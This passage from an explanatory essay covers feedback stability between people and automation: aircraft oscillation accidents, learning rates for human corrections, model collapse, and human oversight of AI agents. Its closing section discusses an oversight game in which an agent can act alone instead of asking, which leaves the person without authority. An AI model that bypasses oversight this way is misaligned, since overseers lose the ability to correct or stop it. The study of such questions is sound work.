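Small trials can also miss rare failures. If none of 41 participants destabilises a controller, as many as 7 per cent of similar people might do so, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The figure rises to 17 per cent for 16 participants and 63 per cent for three. These limits apply only to people and conditions like those in the trial. Fifteen of the 16 participants in Doornebosch and colleagues' experiment were men. Eraslan and colleagues' participants were mostly university students who knew that a fault was coming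 and heard a sound when they had to act.

Even experienced pilots can miss problems in a simulator. Klyde developed the Smart-Cue in a ground simulator, where a combination of spring and friction forces worked best, but the difficulty of landing with it became clear only in flight. Weather also affected the results. The pilot who flew in calm air made smaller, smoother corrections, so Klyde had to slow the simulated actuator from 30 to 25 degrees per second to expose the oscillation.

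## Accidents and incidents in deployed systems

Klyde slowed an actuator on purpose, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Other aircraft have reached their actuators' speed limits unexpectedly, and their flight recorders captured the oscillations that followed. A US military standard quoted in the Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings* defines a pilot-induced oscillation as a sustained or uncontrollable oscillation resulting from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study for NASA, found rate-limited control surfaces in most of the severe cases with flight recordings.

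### How a slow actuator adds delay

Suppose a control surface can turn at no more than 60 degrees per second, and the pilot's commands swing back and forth every 1.5 seconds. The surface can keep up with swings of up to 14 degrees either way. With swings of 30 degrees, it moves at full speed all the time and still falls behind. It is still rising when the command starts to come down, so it reverses 0.17 seconds late. With swings of 60 degrees, the delay is 0.28 seconds. As in the Learjet landings, the delay grows as the pilot corrects harder.

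According to the National Research Council, the actuator goes from almost no lag to a large lag over a small range of command sizes. The failure is hard to find in tests because it occurs only when the loop is already close to instability.

One team tested an F-14 with a backup control module that cut the tail's maximum rate of movement from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew the risk, so they approached a tanker aircraft in small steps. The F-14 handled well until it was about 1.5 metres from the refuelling basket. As the probe touched the basket, the F-14 began to pitch, and it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a later test with a similar result showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled just before contact. The pilot had stopped following the tanker's fuselage and started aiming at the basket, which required accuracy within inches instead of feet.

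### The YF-22 and the Gripen

A prototype YF-22 fighter crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 25 April 1992. The pilot had made one low approach and climbed away without trouble. After the second approach, he selected afterburner and raised the landing gear, and the nose began to swing up and down about 12 metres above the runway. The aircraft hit the runway after four or five swings, but the pilot survived.

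The pilot first thought that something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. Raising the landing gear had changed how strongly the flight computer responded to the stick. The response was much stronger than engineers intended for low, slow flight because thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine nozzles, was still on. They had tuned that setting for high-altitude manoeuvres and had never analysed it near the ground. The test procedure required the team to switch vectoring off at low altitude, but they had not.

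The computer also responded more strongly to large stick movements than to small ones. The National Research Council shows how such a design can start an oscillation. In a precise task, a pilot typically works at about two-thirds of the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. If the computer responds three times as strongly to the part of a stick movement beyond some threshold, a movement one-third larger than the threshold raises the overall gain by half, which brings the loop to the point of instability.

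The recordings fit this account. The nose oscillated at 4.2 radians per second. At that frequency, a tail moving constantly at its top speed of 60 degrees per second would travel about 22 degrees either way, and the recorder showed about 20. The nozzles, with a top speed of 40 degrees per second, would reach 15 degrees and actually reached 14. Both were therefore moving at top speed nearly all the time. If the delay had been constant and only the pilot had corrected the pitch, the delay formula would give a total delay of about 0.37 seconds. Investigators could not reproduce the oscillation with pilots in a simulator.

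The first prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen crashed on landing in 1989 because its control system was too sensitive and too slow. Engineers redesigned the system, but another Gripen crashed during a public display in Stockholm in 1993. Its pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, and the control surfaces reached their maximum angle and then their maximum speed. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, and he reversed the stick, which required the surfaces to move faster than they could.

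The Gripen's flight computer stabilised the aircraft with the same control surfaces that the pilot was commanding, so the pilot's commands also disabled the automatic stabilisation. The delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. If the pilot's reaction added 0.2 seconds, the highest stable gain in the delay formula fell from about 5.2 per second to 1.6. McRuer and colleagues measured pilots working at gains of 3 to 5 per second, so a normal way of flying would have become unstable within moments. The aircraft pitched up steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, but nobody was hurt.

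### Olympic Airways Flight 3838

On 14 September 1999, a Falcon 900B business jet was carrying a Greek government delegation from Athens to Bucharest. Ten pitch oscillations in 24 seconds threw passengers without seat belts against the ceiling, and seven died. The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000) gives this as the most probable sequence:

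1. During the climb, a light warned of a fault in the unit that makes the control column stiffer at high speed. The unit had failed in its low-speed setting, which left the column light. The captain tested the column's resistance and judged it normal.
2. In the descent, the crew probably selected a new altitude just as the autopilot was about to level off, which cancelled the manoeuvre. The captain pulled gently on the column, probably to help the aircraft level off.
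3. The autopilot countered the pull as it would counter a gust, by trimming the nose down. The captain felt growing resistance and pulled harder.
4. The pull turned the autopilot's motor faster than a safety monitor allowed, and the autopilot disconnected. The resistance dropped by about 100 newtons within a fifth of a second, and the captain pulled the column back quickly.
5. A second autopilot computer took over, but the captain was now pushing against it, and it disconnected too. His corrections then drove the aircraft up and down.

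The light column multiplied the captain's gain. In his first large pull, about 120 newtons moved the column to 14 degrees, whereas with a working unit the same force would have moved it to 4. The captain had almost no time to adapt to the lighter column, and he had just spent several seconds pulling against a motor.

The investigators give no figure for the delay, but the swings lasted 2.4 seconds on average, which corresponds to a total delay of 0.6 seconds in the delay formula. The investigators do not list a slow actuator among the causes. The aircraft's acceleration ranged from +4.7 to −3.26 g, exceeding its design limits of +2.6 and −1 g.

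The crew reduced thrust, and the captain regained control as the speed fell from 615 to below 480 kilometres per hour. At 480, the same elevator angle produces about 40 per cent less force than at 615. During the recovery he also held the column steadily back at 5 to 7 degrees instead of reversing it, which largely removed him from the control loop. In certification tests of the same fault, oscillations had died out when the pilots let go of the column.

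The account of the opening seconds is partly reconstructed, because the flight recorder stored the column's position only once a second and the cockpit voice recorder had stopped working before the flight. The investigators calculated the missing column movements from the speed of the autopilot's motor, and the manufacturer's simulations matched the result.

After the accident, the French regulator limited aircraft with this fault to 260 knots (about 480 km/h). The flight manuals for British and Canadian Falcons already had such a limit. The investigators recommended autopilots that disconnect without a jolt. EASA's *Pilot Training* (2013), a bulletin on artificial control feel from the European regulator, cites this accident and a later business-jet upset near Moscow in 2010.

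Engineers made similar changes after three less serious oscillations that the National Research Council describes:

| Aircraft | Limit reached | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| C-17, test flight, 1993 | Ailerons at 37 degrees per second | Lower gain and less filtering, which shortened the lag |
| Boeing 777, test flight, 1994 | Elevators at 40 to 45 degrees per second | Gain on the accumulated error cut from 8 to 3 at touchdown |
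| Airbus A320, in service, 1995 | Pilot's stick at its stops | Weaker response to the stick |

Airbus had already developed the A320 modification after about ten earlier incidents, but regulators had not made it mandatory, and Northwest Airlines had not installed it on the aircraft that oscillated. The pilots also did not know that Airbus recommended a different flap setting in turbulence.

### When the automation has too much authority

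The autopilot and the captain pulled against each other for only three or four seconds in the Falcon, but for longer on China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. Pilots and autopilots trim an aircraft by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, which holds the nose up or down without force on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface at the stabiliser's rear edge.

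According to the National Research Council's account, the pilot was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally pressed the switch for a go-around, a climb away from the runway. The crew noticed and switched off the automatic throttle, but then engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to return to the approach. The autopilots were in go-around mode and trimmed the nose up, while the pilot pushed it down with the elevator. When he finally disconnected them and added thrust to climb away, the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft slowed to 144 kilometres per hour and stalled at about 550 metres, and the pilot could not recover. The crash killed 264 people.

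Two commands that cancel each other can hide how large both have become. Suppose the trim adds one unit of nose-up effect each second and the pilot can cancel at most ten units with the elevator. The aircraft stays on its path for ten seconds, so its position gives no warning, but by then the pilot can't cancel any more. If he releases the column, all ten units take effect at once. In a similar case, an ATR 72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. Its autopilot masked a loss of roll control, probably caused by ice, and the pilots never regained stable flight after it disconnected.

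The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that trimmed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow. Uzun and Yildiz attribute its failures to a fixed assignment of authority and faulty sensor data, which together led to repeated unwanted interventions. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Each automatic command could turn the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. But if the pilot trimmed back and the sensor still gave a high reading, the system could act again about five seconds later. If a pilot reverses 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, half a degree remains after the first correction and 4 degrees remain after the eighth, even though no command has exceeded its limit.

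In the running equation, the deviation is limited to gU/m only because the automation keeps removing it. A stabiliser stays where the last command left it, so for the trim setting m is zero and gU/m has no finite value. The setting can therefore keep growing until the stabiliser reaches its mechanical stop. Limiting how fast the trim moves does not prevent this, because a slow movement can continue for a long time.

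To guarantee that the pilot can always recover, a designer has to limit the automation's total effect. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading. It also cannot trim further than the pilot can counteract with the column. The tube that Uzun and Yildiz place around a simulated flight similarly limits how far the assistance can move the aircraft, regardless of the number of commands.

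A simple cap on total movement would not work for every automatic system. On Flight 3838, the stabiliser moved about 4 degrees between the first minutes of the climb and the fast descent, mostly through normal trimming. A designer can allow such changes and still limit the movement that the pilot is resisting.

### What the accident record can establish

These cases show that the failures the proofs predict happen in real aircraft with trained pilots. In the recordings, they usually happen during a precise or urgent task, just after something has changed, such as the landing-gear position or the autopilot mode.

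A recording can show that a control surface reached its rate limit, the fastest it can move, but it may not show whether this started the oscillation or happened after the swings were already large. The National Research Council considers it likely that rate limits start some severe oscillations, but says that nobody has documented or understood the process well.

Accident reports also cannot show how often such failures occur. Nearly every fly-by-wire aircraft had an oscillation or a similar event during development, yet airlines and air forces reported very few in service. The National Research Council calls this a "curious disconnect". Test flights may have uncovered the worst faults, but test aircraft also carry far better recorders, and at the time nobody had to report these events in service. The council's committee therefore could not assess the danger to operational fleets.

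It is even harder to find out how often human correction saves a flight. If pilots catch 999 automation faults and make the thousandth worse, investigators may write one report, about the thousandth. Even the incidents described here include helpful interventions. The other pilot helped to end the 777's oscillation, and the A320's crew broke off their approach and later landed safely. Nobody can calculate from accidents alone whether giving pilots more or less authority would save lives. Researchers have begun to look for data on how people contribute to safety. The proceedings of the aviation psychology symposium ISAP (2021) include papers on how to collect it, one of which uses operators' own descriptions from a reporting system.

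### Who caused the oscillation

Many specialists dislike the term "pilot-induced oscillation" because it suggests that the pilot is at fault. Malmquist (2012), writing on a personal blog, lists the alternatives. Some keep the initials and say "pilot-involved oscillation", while the US Air Force's flight test centre prefers "pilot-in-the-loop oscillation". Others use "aircraft-pilot coupling", which also covers events without oscillation, such as the Gripen's final pitch-up.

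The National Research Council accepts that some events are caused by pilot error, because pilots sometimes use the wrong method for the task, but it attributes most severe events to the aircraft's design. Someone studying a recording afterwards can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot usually can't work it out in the few seconds available.

Experience with the aircraft matters. During tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960, seven of fifteen oscillations happened to pilots on their first flight in it. In mild cases, a pilot can let go of the stick and learn to fly more gently, but the YF-22's pilot could not do this because the aircraft was only 12 metres above a runway.

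The stability condition depends on the product of gain and delay around the whole loop, so it cannot establish who is to blame. On Flight 3838, either gentler inputs from the captain or a working feel unit might have prevented the accident. The condition is more useful for choosing a remedy. A designer can lower the gain for every later flight, whereas each pilot has to recognise the problem and hold back under stress.

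Investigators and courts have divided the blame for Flight 3838 in different ways. The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate lists four causes: the captain's inputs, the crew's overriding of the autopilot, poor assessment of the feel-unit fault, and unfastened seat belts. The airline had recorded eight faults connected with the warning light in less than four years without consulting the manufacturer. According to the journalist Learmount, a leaked Greek report put the malfunction first but also said that the pilots had dismissed the warning light as false. A court in Athens convicted the captain of manslaughter in 2002, and an appeal court later reduced and suspended his sentence.

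The captain's training on another aircraft may also have contributed. He had flown the Boeing 737-400 for about eight times as many hours as the Falcon. A firm push or pull on the controls makes the Boeing's autopilot follow the pilot, but on the Falcon the pilot has to press a button first.

Less than four weeks after Flight 3838, another Falcon 900B, flying in the United States, began to oscillate as its copilot levelled off. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999* gives the official probable cause as the copilot's improper use of the autopilot. It also notes that neither the autopilot manual nor the aircraft manual explicitly warned pilots against overriding the autopilot by hand.

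Blaming pilots can also make the accident record less complete. The National Research Council found that airline pilots rarely learn to recognise these oscillations and often attribute them to their own poor flying. It suspects that many pilots therefore never report them.

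## Corrections that change the machine itself

When a driver pulls the wheel and lets go, the effect of the pull fades at rate m. Some machines also learn from the pull. Suppose a lane-keeping system stores the line the driver seems to prefer, and after each correction moves this line a share α of the way to where the driver steered. If α is 0.5, a driver who moves 40 centimetres to the right to avoid a lorry shifts the stored line 20 centimetres to the right. The line stays there after the lorry has gone, until the driver corrects it again.

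The weight α is a learning rate and behaves much like a gain. Each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the driver wants the line 30 centimetres further right, an α of 0.5 leaves an error of 15 centimetres after one correction and 7.5 after two. An α of 1.5 overshoots by 15 centimetres and then by 7.5 in the other direction. If α is above 2, each correction makes the error larger. If the system applies each correction one round late, this limit falls from 2 to 1.

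A low learning rate averages out inconsistent corrections. If the driver's corrections scatter by 10 centimetres, the stored line also scatters by 10 centimetres at an α of 1, but by only 2.3 at an α of 0.1. Learning is also slower at 0.1, where it takes seven corrections to halve an error. Without corrections, an error in the stored line persists, because the line's own recovery rate is zero, like that of the 737 MAX's stabiliser.

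### An expert's signal inside a model's update

Meesala's software, SCI, applies this kind of correction to a model's explanations. It scores their clarity from 0 to 1 and compares the score with a target. Let e be the target minus the score. Each update adds this to the model's parameters:

η (e ∇SP + λ u_h)

Here ∇SP is the direction in parameter space that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. The expert's signal u_h has a magnitude of at most U and is weighted by λ. If the step takes a parameter outside its permitted range, the software moves it back to the edge.

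Meesala's stability condition is λ < μ/(Uc). The constant μ measures how fast the model's own updates reduce the error, like m in the running equation. The constant c is an upper bound on how sensitive the score is to the expert's signal. Meesala extended the stability analysis in the second version of the paper, which appeared in November 2025.

The proof follows the quantity V = ½e², which should fall with every update. Leaving out terms that become negligible for small steps, its first inequality is

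change in V ≤ −η μ e² + η λ U |e|

and its second is

change in V ≤ −η (μ − λ U c) e²

The expert's term is proportional to the error in the first line but to the square of the error in the second. That replacement is valid only if |e| is no larger than c e², so the error must be at least 1/c. Below that size, the second inequality doesn't follow from the first, so the proof fails for the small errors it must cover to show that the error vanishes.

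The extra factor of e appears earlier in the appendix, where the expression for the change in the score multiplies the expert's signal by the error, although the update rule multiplies it only by λ. The appendix also assumes only that the gradient is at least √μ times the error. This makes the model's own restoring term proportional to the fourth power of the error, which is weaker near zero than the square the proof uses.

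Under the first inequality, V is guaranteed to fall only while |e| is larger than λU/μ. An expert who keeps pushing the wrong way can therefore hold the error at about λU/μ, the counterpart of gU/m for the driver. Suppose the score equals the model's single parameter, so that μ and c are both 1, and let U = 1 and λ = 0.3. The condition allows any weight below 1, but if the expert pushes the score down with full strength at every update, the error settles at 0.3 from any starting point, including zero.

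Meesala also describes the loop, with its safeguards, as input-to-state stable. The first inequality supports this weaker claim for every λ. A threshold appears only if the expert's signal shrinks with the error, with size at most k|e|. The expert's term is then proportional to e², and V falls if λ is below μ/k, just as the driver's weight had to be below m/k.

At the largest weight that Meesala's condition allows, the residual error is 1/c. If c is 1, that error is as large as the whole range of the score, so meeting the condition may guarantee very little. The experiments use a default weight of 0.3, and the calculated limit is 0.75, which gives a possible residual error of 0.4/c.

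The software has safeguards that the inequality leaves out. It accepts an update only if the score does not fall, which would stop the expert in the example from making a good explanation less clear. But the same rule can block a justified correction. If a heart monitor confidently attributes the signal from a loose electrode to a heart problem, the expert may have to make the explanation less clear before correcting it. The software's main loop also does not use the expert's corrections while the error is below a threshold, and they are stored for an occasional slower update. The expert therefore has the least immediate influence when the score is on target, even if the explanation is wrong.

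### What the SCI experiments tested

No human corrected the model in Meesala's main experiments. According to the evaluation section, it ran automatically and received simulated feedback only once the correct answer had become available. Three experts each rated 50 explanations and preferred SCI's to those of a conventional method on all four criteria. But they judged finished explanations and did not change the model, so their ratings do not show whether it stays stable under human correction.

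Meesala did vary the weight of the simulated corrections:

| Weight λ | Behaviour of V | Average steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Fell steadily in 98.7% of trials | 24.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Fluctuated in 3.2% of trials | 19.8 |
| 0.8 or more | Oscillated in 24.5% of trials, diverged in 4.2% | – |

Meesala estimates from these trials that the critical weight is about 0.73, close to the calculated 0.75. This match may result from how the software computes the correction, which makes it weaker support for the condition than it appears. Part of the signal is the gradient of a cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the model's answer approaches the corrected one. Such a signal is roughly proportional to the error, and the sound version of the proof implies a threshold for signals of that kind. The trials don't test corrections that stay large because the expert is stubborn, mistaken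 or correcting something the score doesn't measure.

A separate test with bad feedback comes closer to that case. Adversarial corrections raised the error by 42 per cent without protection and by 4 per cent with all the safeguards active. Systematically biased corrections raised it by 28 and 2 per cent, respectively. The safeguards evidently work, partly by reducing the weight given to human corrections when disagreement or uncertainty is high. This reduces the residual error from bad corrections, but also the effect of good ones.

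Meesala reports that three to five corrections per session make the error fall about 1.8 times as fast. This figure appears only in the discussion, and no experiment in the evaluation or appendix supports it. The closest measurements are in the table, where a larger weight shortened convergence by a factor of about 1.2.

There is also little support for the general claim that suitable impedance and gain steady a team of human and machine. Meesala cites reference 11, a paper on barrier functions. The numbering seems to be off by two, because reference 13 is Hogan's paper on impedance control. Hogan's paper can justify an analogy, but it has no result about experts who change a model's parameters.

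### Goal inference as an integrator

A machine can also store an estimate of what the person wants. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, studied a robot that infers which of several objects its user is trying to reach. The hindsight optimization that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested relies on this kind of inference. Aronson and Short treat the robot and its inference as one machine that the user has to control, and analyze how that machine responds without making assumptions about how the user behaves.

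The robot assigns a probability to each goal. After every command, it multiplies each probability by how likely that command would be if the user had that goal. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms. If there are two goals and ℓ is the logarithm of the odds between them, then

ℓ_new = ℓ_old + v

where v is the evidence in the latest command. The belief is a pure integrator: it adds up its input and has no tendency to return.

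Suppose a user steers towards the left of two cups, and each command is twice as likely from someone who wants that cup as from someone who wants the other. After ten commands the odds in favour of the left cup are about 1,000 to 1, and after 60 they are more than a billion billion to 1. If the user then decides on the right cup, 60 equally clear commands are needed to bring the odds back to even. Until then the robot keeps helping with the wrong cup. The original algorithm assumes that users never change goals, and under that assumption adding up all the evidence is correct.

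Aronson and Short propose a decay factor d between 0 and 1:

ℓ_new = d ℓ_old + v

With d at 0.9, the evidence levels off at the value of ten commands, however long the user continues. After a change of mind, seven commands are enough to reverse the odds, compared with 69 when d is 0.99. The decay gives the belief a recovery rate, which it lacked before, but it also makes the robot lose earlier evidence. If the user pauses for ten steps and the robot treats the pause as no evidence, a d of 0.9 reduces the stored evidence by about two thirds. Aronson and Short also suggest responding to changes in the user's input, and they leave tests with users to later studies.

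Their analysis also shows that in open space, with a simple measure of progress towards each goal, the robot always heads for the region enclosed by the goals, whatever the user commands. Inside that region, the user controls only an invisible target, the average of the goals' positions weighted by their probabilities. If two cups are a metre apart and the right-hand cup has a probability of 75 per cent, the robot heads for a point 75 centimetres from the left-hand cup. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that this indirect control may explain why users are often dissatisfied with assistance that improves their results. A decay factor would not help a user who wants an object that isn't on the robot's list of goals.

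### Learning rules for imperfect teachers

People who correct a robot by pushing its arm often push too hard or in slightly the wrong direction. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot carrying a cup past a pitcher. If the user overcorrects, the robot may alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and never settle on what the user wants.

The robot describes the user's preferences with a few numbers, such as how strongly to avoid the pitcher and how high to hold the cup. Let e be the difference between the true numbers and the robot's estimate, and let s be the step by which one correction changes the estimate. The estimate gets closer to the truth if

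‖s‖² < 2 e·s

When only one number is being estimated, this means the step must go in the right direction and be less than twice the remaining error. This is the same limit of 2 on the learning rate. A step of fixed size meets the condition at first but fails once the error is less than half the step. The estimate then jumps back and forth around the right value.

When a robot estimates several preferences, a correction can improve one estimate and worsen another. Suppose its estimate for the pitcher is off by 1 and its estimate for the height is right. A push that reduces the pitcher error by 0.4 but shifts the height estimate by 0.9 raises the total error (the square root of the summed squares) from 1 to 1.08. If the height estimate shifts by only 0.4, the total error falls to 0.72.

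Mehta and colleagues use the condition to design the learning rule. They start with an ordinary rule and add a correction from a neural network, which they train on simulated people before the robot works with a real one. The designer supplies a guess about which preferences are likely and a model of how people make mistakes. Training adjusts the network so that as many simulated actions as possible satisfy the condition. The network's correction can't be larger than the original rule's step, so it can at most double that step or cancel it.

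This makes convergence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The network minimises the sum of the left side minus the right side over all simulated actions, so a large success on one action can outweigh a failure on another. In simulations, the new rule beat four alternatives when the simulated people resembled those in training. When their preferences came from an unexpected range, it did about as well as the existing methods. When the people were much noisier and more biased than in training, the rule lost its advantage in a driving task but kept it in a robot arm task.

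Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, using StROL and two earlier methods that filter out unclear corrections. They spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL (F(2, 22) = 5.6). Regret, which measures how much worse the robot's path is than the ideal one by the user's preferences, was also lower (F(1.3, 14.7) = 9.1). These statistics imply that the choice of method accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in correction time within participants, and about 45 per cent for regret. With the earlier methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time without success and others gave up early.

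Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive and as a better learner. The statistics for these ratings are less reliable because their degrees of freedom are calculated for 36 independent raters, but only 12 people took part, each rating every method on three tasks.

The study did not include the ordinary learning rule without the network, so it can't show how much the network contributed with real people. Nothing the robot learned carried over between trials either. The experiment therefore tested how fast a correction takes effect, but not what happens when a mistaken one persists for weeks.

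Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that if the network's influence is too strong, the robot may be able to learn only the preferences that the designer expected. One of the three tasks lay outside that range, but the average results combine it with the other two. The user of such a robot would be in a similar position to Aronson and Short's user who wants an unlisted object.

### Models retrained on their own output

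Another learning loop forms when generative models train on text and images produced by earlier models as well as by people. If too little of the data comes from people, each generation copies and amplifies the errors of the last, a failure that researchers call model collapse.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) gave an early stability proof in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. They first showed how collapse happens when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to data and each round's data are drawn from the previous curve. The expected spread shrinks by a constant factor each round, until almost every sample is the same. With 100 samples per round, the spread falls by about a quarter of a per cent each time, which leaves 8 per cent of the original after 1,000 rounds.

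Real data can prevent this. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and enough of the training data is real. In their experiments with face images, a model trained repeatedly on only its own output got visibly worse. When half the images were real and half synthetic, quality stayed close to what retraining on real images produced.

In the simplest case, a model estimates only an average, and a share s of its data is synthetic. The model inherits a fraction s of its predecessor's error and adds some new random error. With s at 0.5, the accumulated error levels off at about 1.15 times the error of one round. With s at 0.99, it levels off at about 7 times, and with s at 1 it grows without limit. This is consistent with *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and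 finds that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

But training and sampling may also amplify errors. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, model this with a feedback equation. Let p be the model's probabilities for its possible outputs, h the corresponding probabilities in human data, and r the ratio of human to synthetic data. In suitable units of time,

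dp/dt = S(p) − p + r (h − p) + ε

S(p) describes how the model samples. When the temperature T is below 1, S makes likely outputs even likelier. The last term, ε, is the training error. The human data acts as a restoring force, and r plays a similar role to m.

When a model has two possible outputs that are equally common in human data, sampling at temperature T multiplies a small deviation from this balance by 1/T. The deviation shrinks only if r, the ratio of human to synthetic data, is larger than 1/T − 1. At a temperature of 1, any amount of human data is enough. At 0.8, there must be more than one human item for every four synthetic ones, and at 0.5 there must be more human than synthetic data. If there is only half as much human as synthetic data at 0.5, the model drifts to producing one of the outputs about 79 per cent of the time. A steady training error leaves a lasting deviation,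 as a driver's constant pull did. At a temperature of 0.8 with equal amounts of human and synthetic data, an error of 0.03 shifts the balance by about 0.04.

Marchi and colleagues prove a condition for any number of outputs. It requires, among other things, that r times the probability of the rarest output exceed the training error, so rare outputs need the most protection. Earlier work compared two sets of probabilities by Euclidean distance, which is misleading when there are many outputs. If two models each spread their probability evenly over different halves of 10,000 outputs, they have no outputs in common, yet their Euclidean distance is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use a distance that stays large in this case. By their estimate, keeping the error falling in step with the number of outputs requires a ratio of human data that rises faster than that number to the power 2.5. Ten times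 as many outputs would then require a ratio over 300 times as high.

That is an upper bound on how much human data is needed, and probably a very loose one. For the two-output model at a temperature of 0.5, the theorem requires at least 16 times as much human data as synthetic data, but direct calculation shows that having more human than synthetic data is enough.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports experiments with milder mixtures, using synthetic shares of up to 50 per cent over one to three rounds. Models kept their performance with 10 to 20 per cent synthetic data, and deteriorated faster as the share rose towards 50 per cent. Three rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), proofs that mixing helps now exist for many simple methods, including linear models,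 kernel methods and some classifiers. None of this work establishes a single safe share of synthetic data for large language models.

Developers can also keep all their old data instead of replacing it, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists among the remedies. If each round adds an equal batch of synthetic data, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and the hundredth is a hundredth, so each new batch's errors count for less. In the averaging example, the total error never exceeds about 1.3 times the first round's, even though the real share of the data falls towards zero. However, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for accumulated data typically assume simple parametric models and a growing supply of real data.

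Accumulating data has the same drawback as the robot's growing confidence about the cup. If people's preferences change after 100 rounds, one new batch of human data moves the average only about 1 per cent of the way toward the new preferences.

### How far the analogy with gain holds

When a person repeatedly corrects a single number, the analogy with a control loop is nearly exact. The learning rate has a stability limit, late corrections lower that limit, and errors that don't fade leave a residual. The analogy is less useful for a large model, because one correction affects many behaviours and its effect depends on the parameters at that moment. For example, a push can change both the robot's distance from the pitcher and the height of the cup, and no single gain describes both effects.

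Giving human input more weight can also have opposite effects in two similar loops. In SCI, the clarity score defines the target, so an expert's disagreement with it counts as a disturbance, and weighting the expert's input more heavily allows a larger residual. A larger share of human data reduces the residual in retraining, because there the human data defines the target. A designer has to decide which signal better reflects what people want before choosing its weight, and can't make that decision from a stability proof.

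The gain is also harder to measure. An engineer can find a pilot's gain by adding a known disturbance and recording the response. A robot that learns preferences never observes the true ones, so it can't calculate its remaining error or check whether a step is too large. Mehta and colleagues could check this in training only because they had chosen the simulated people's preferences.

Finally, stopping the corrections doesn't undo them. The Falcon's oscillations in certification tests died out once the pilots let go, but a model keeps whatever error it has when an expert stops correcting it or an engineer sets its learning rate to zero. Recovery requires better corrections, a decay term or a saved earlier version, and someone has to notice the error.

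## What carries over to human oversight of AI

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and uses the results to choose the next one. A person who supervises an agent closes a second loop around it, much as the driver did around the lane-keeping system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. In control terms, the person observes the agent's work, decides whether something is wrong and, if so, rejects an action, corrects a result or stops the agent. The loop is open if any of these steps fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

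Oversight often consists of several loops that run at different speeds. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, while a system designer looks for declining accuracy across many cases and eventually retrains the model. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, oversight begins even earlier, when developers configure an agent and plan its task. At that stage they are setting a target, because the agent has not yet made errors to correct.

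### Formal results and borrowed vocabulary

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an AI agent that adjusts a machine's controller while the machine is running. The agent may tune the controller's parameters, switch between controllers, rearrange the components and revise the goal. Without these changes or any delay, deviations shrink at a rate γ, which plays the role of m. Each change uses up part of γ, and the machine is stable if some of it is left over:

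γ > A + B + βτ + (ln ν)/T

A is the penalty for tuning parameters, and B is the penalty for revising goals. The total delay is τ, and β is the penalty per second of delay. Switching controllers can multiply the measured deviation by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches. Rearranging components adds another term like the one for switching.

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second, of which tuning uses 0.1 and delay uses 0.15. If each switch can double the measured deviation, the agent must wait at least 2.8 seconds between switches on average. If the delay doubles, the minimum average wait rises to 6.9 seconds. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget, because an agent that takes longer to decide must switch less often. In a simulation without tuning or delay, the condition required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the machine became unstable at about 1.2 seconds.

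The assumptions of the full theorem, as printed, contradict each other. They require an energy-like measure to stay above zero whenever the agent's parameters differ from zero, but also to shrink towards zero while those parameters stay fixed. Eslami and Yu's first theorem, which covers only tuning and switching, avoids this because its measure depends only on the machine's deviation. Using the same kind of measure would probably repair the full theorem.

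Even a repaired theorem wouldn't cover a supervisor who reacts to the machine, because Eslami and Yu treat human instructions as a signal from outside the loop. They also assume that the agent never misunderstands those instructions, and they acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for a large language model.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the person's choices as well as the agent's. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees. The person can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person oversees at the same step, so the person has no authority when the agent acts alone. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily.

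By their Theorem 1, if the agent gains by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the person does not lose. The proof needs two conditions:

1. The game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes behaviour.
2. The rest of the person's payoff does not fall when the agent stops asking.

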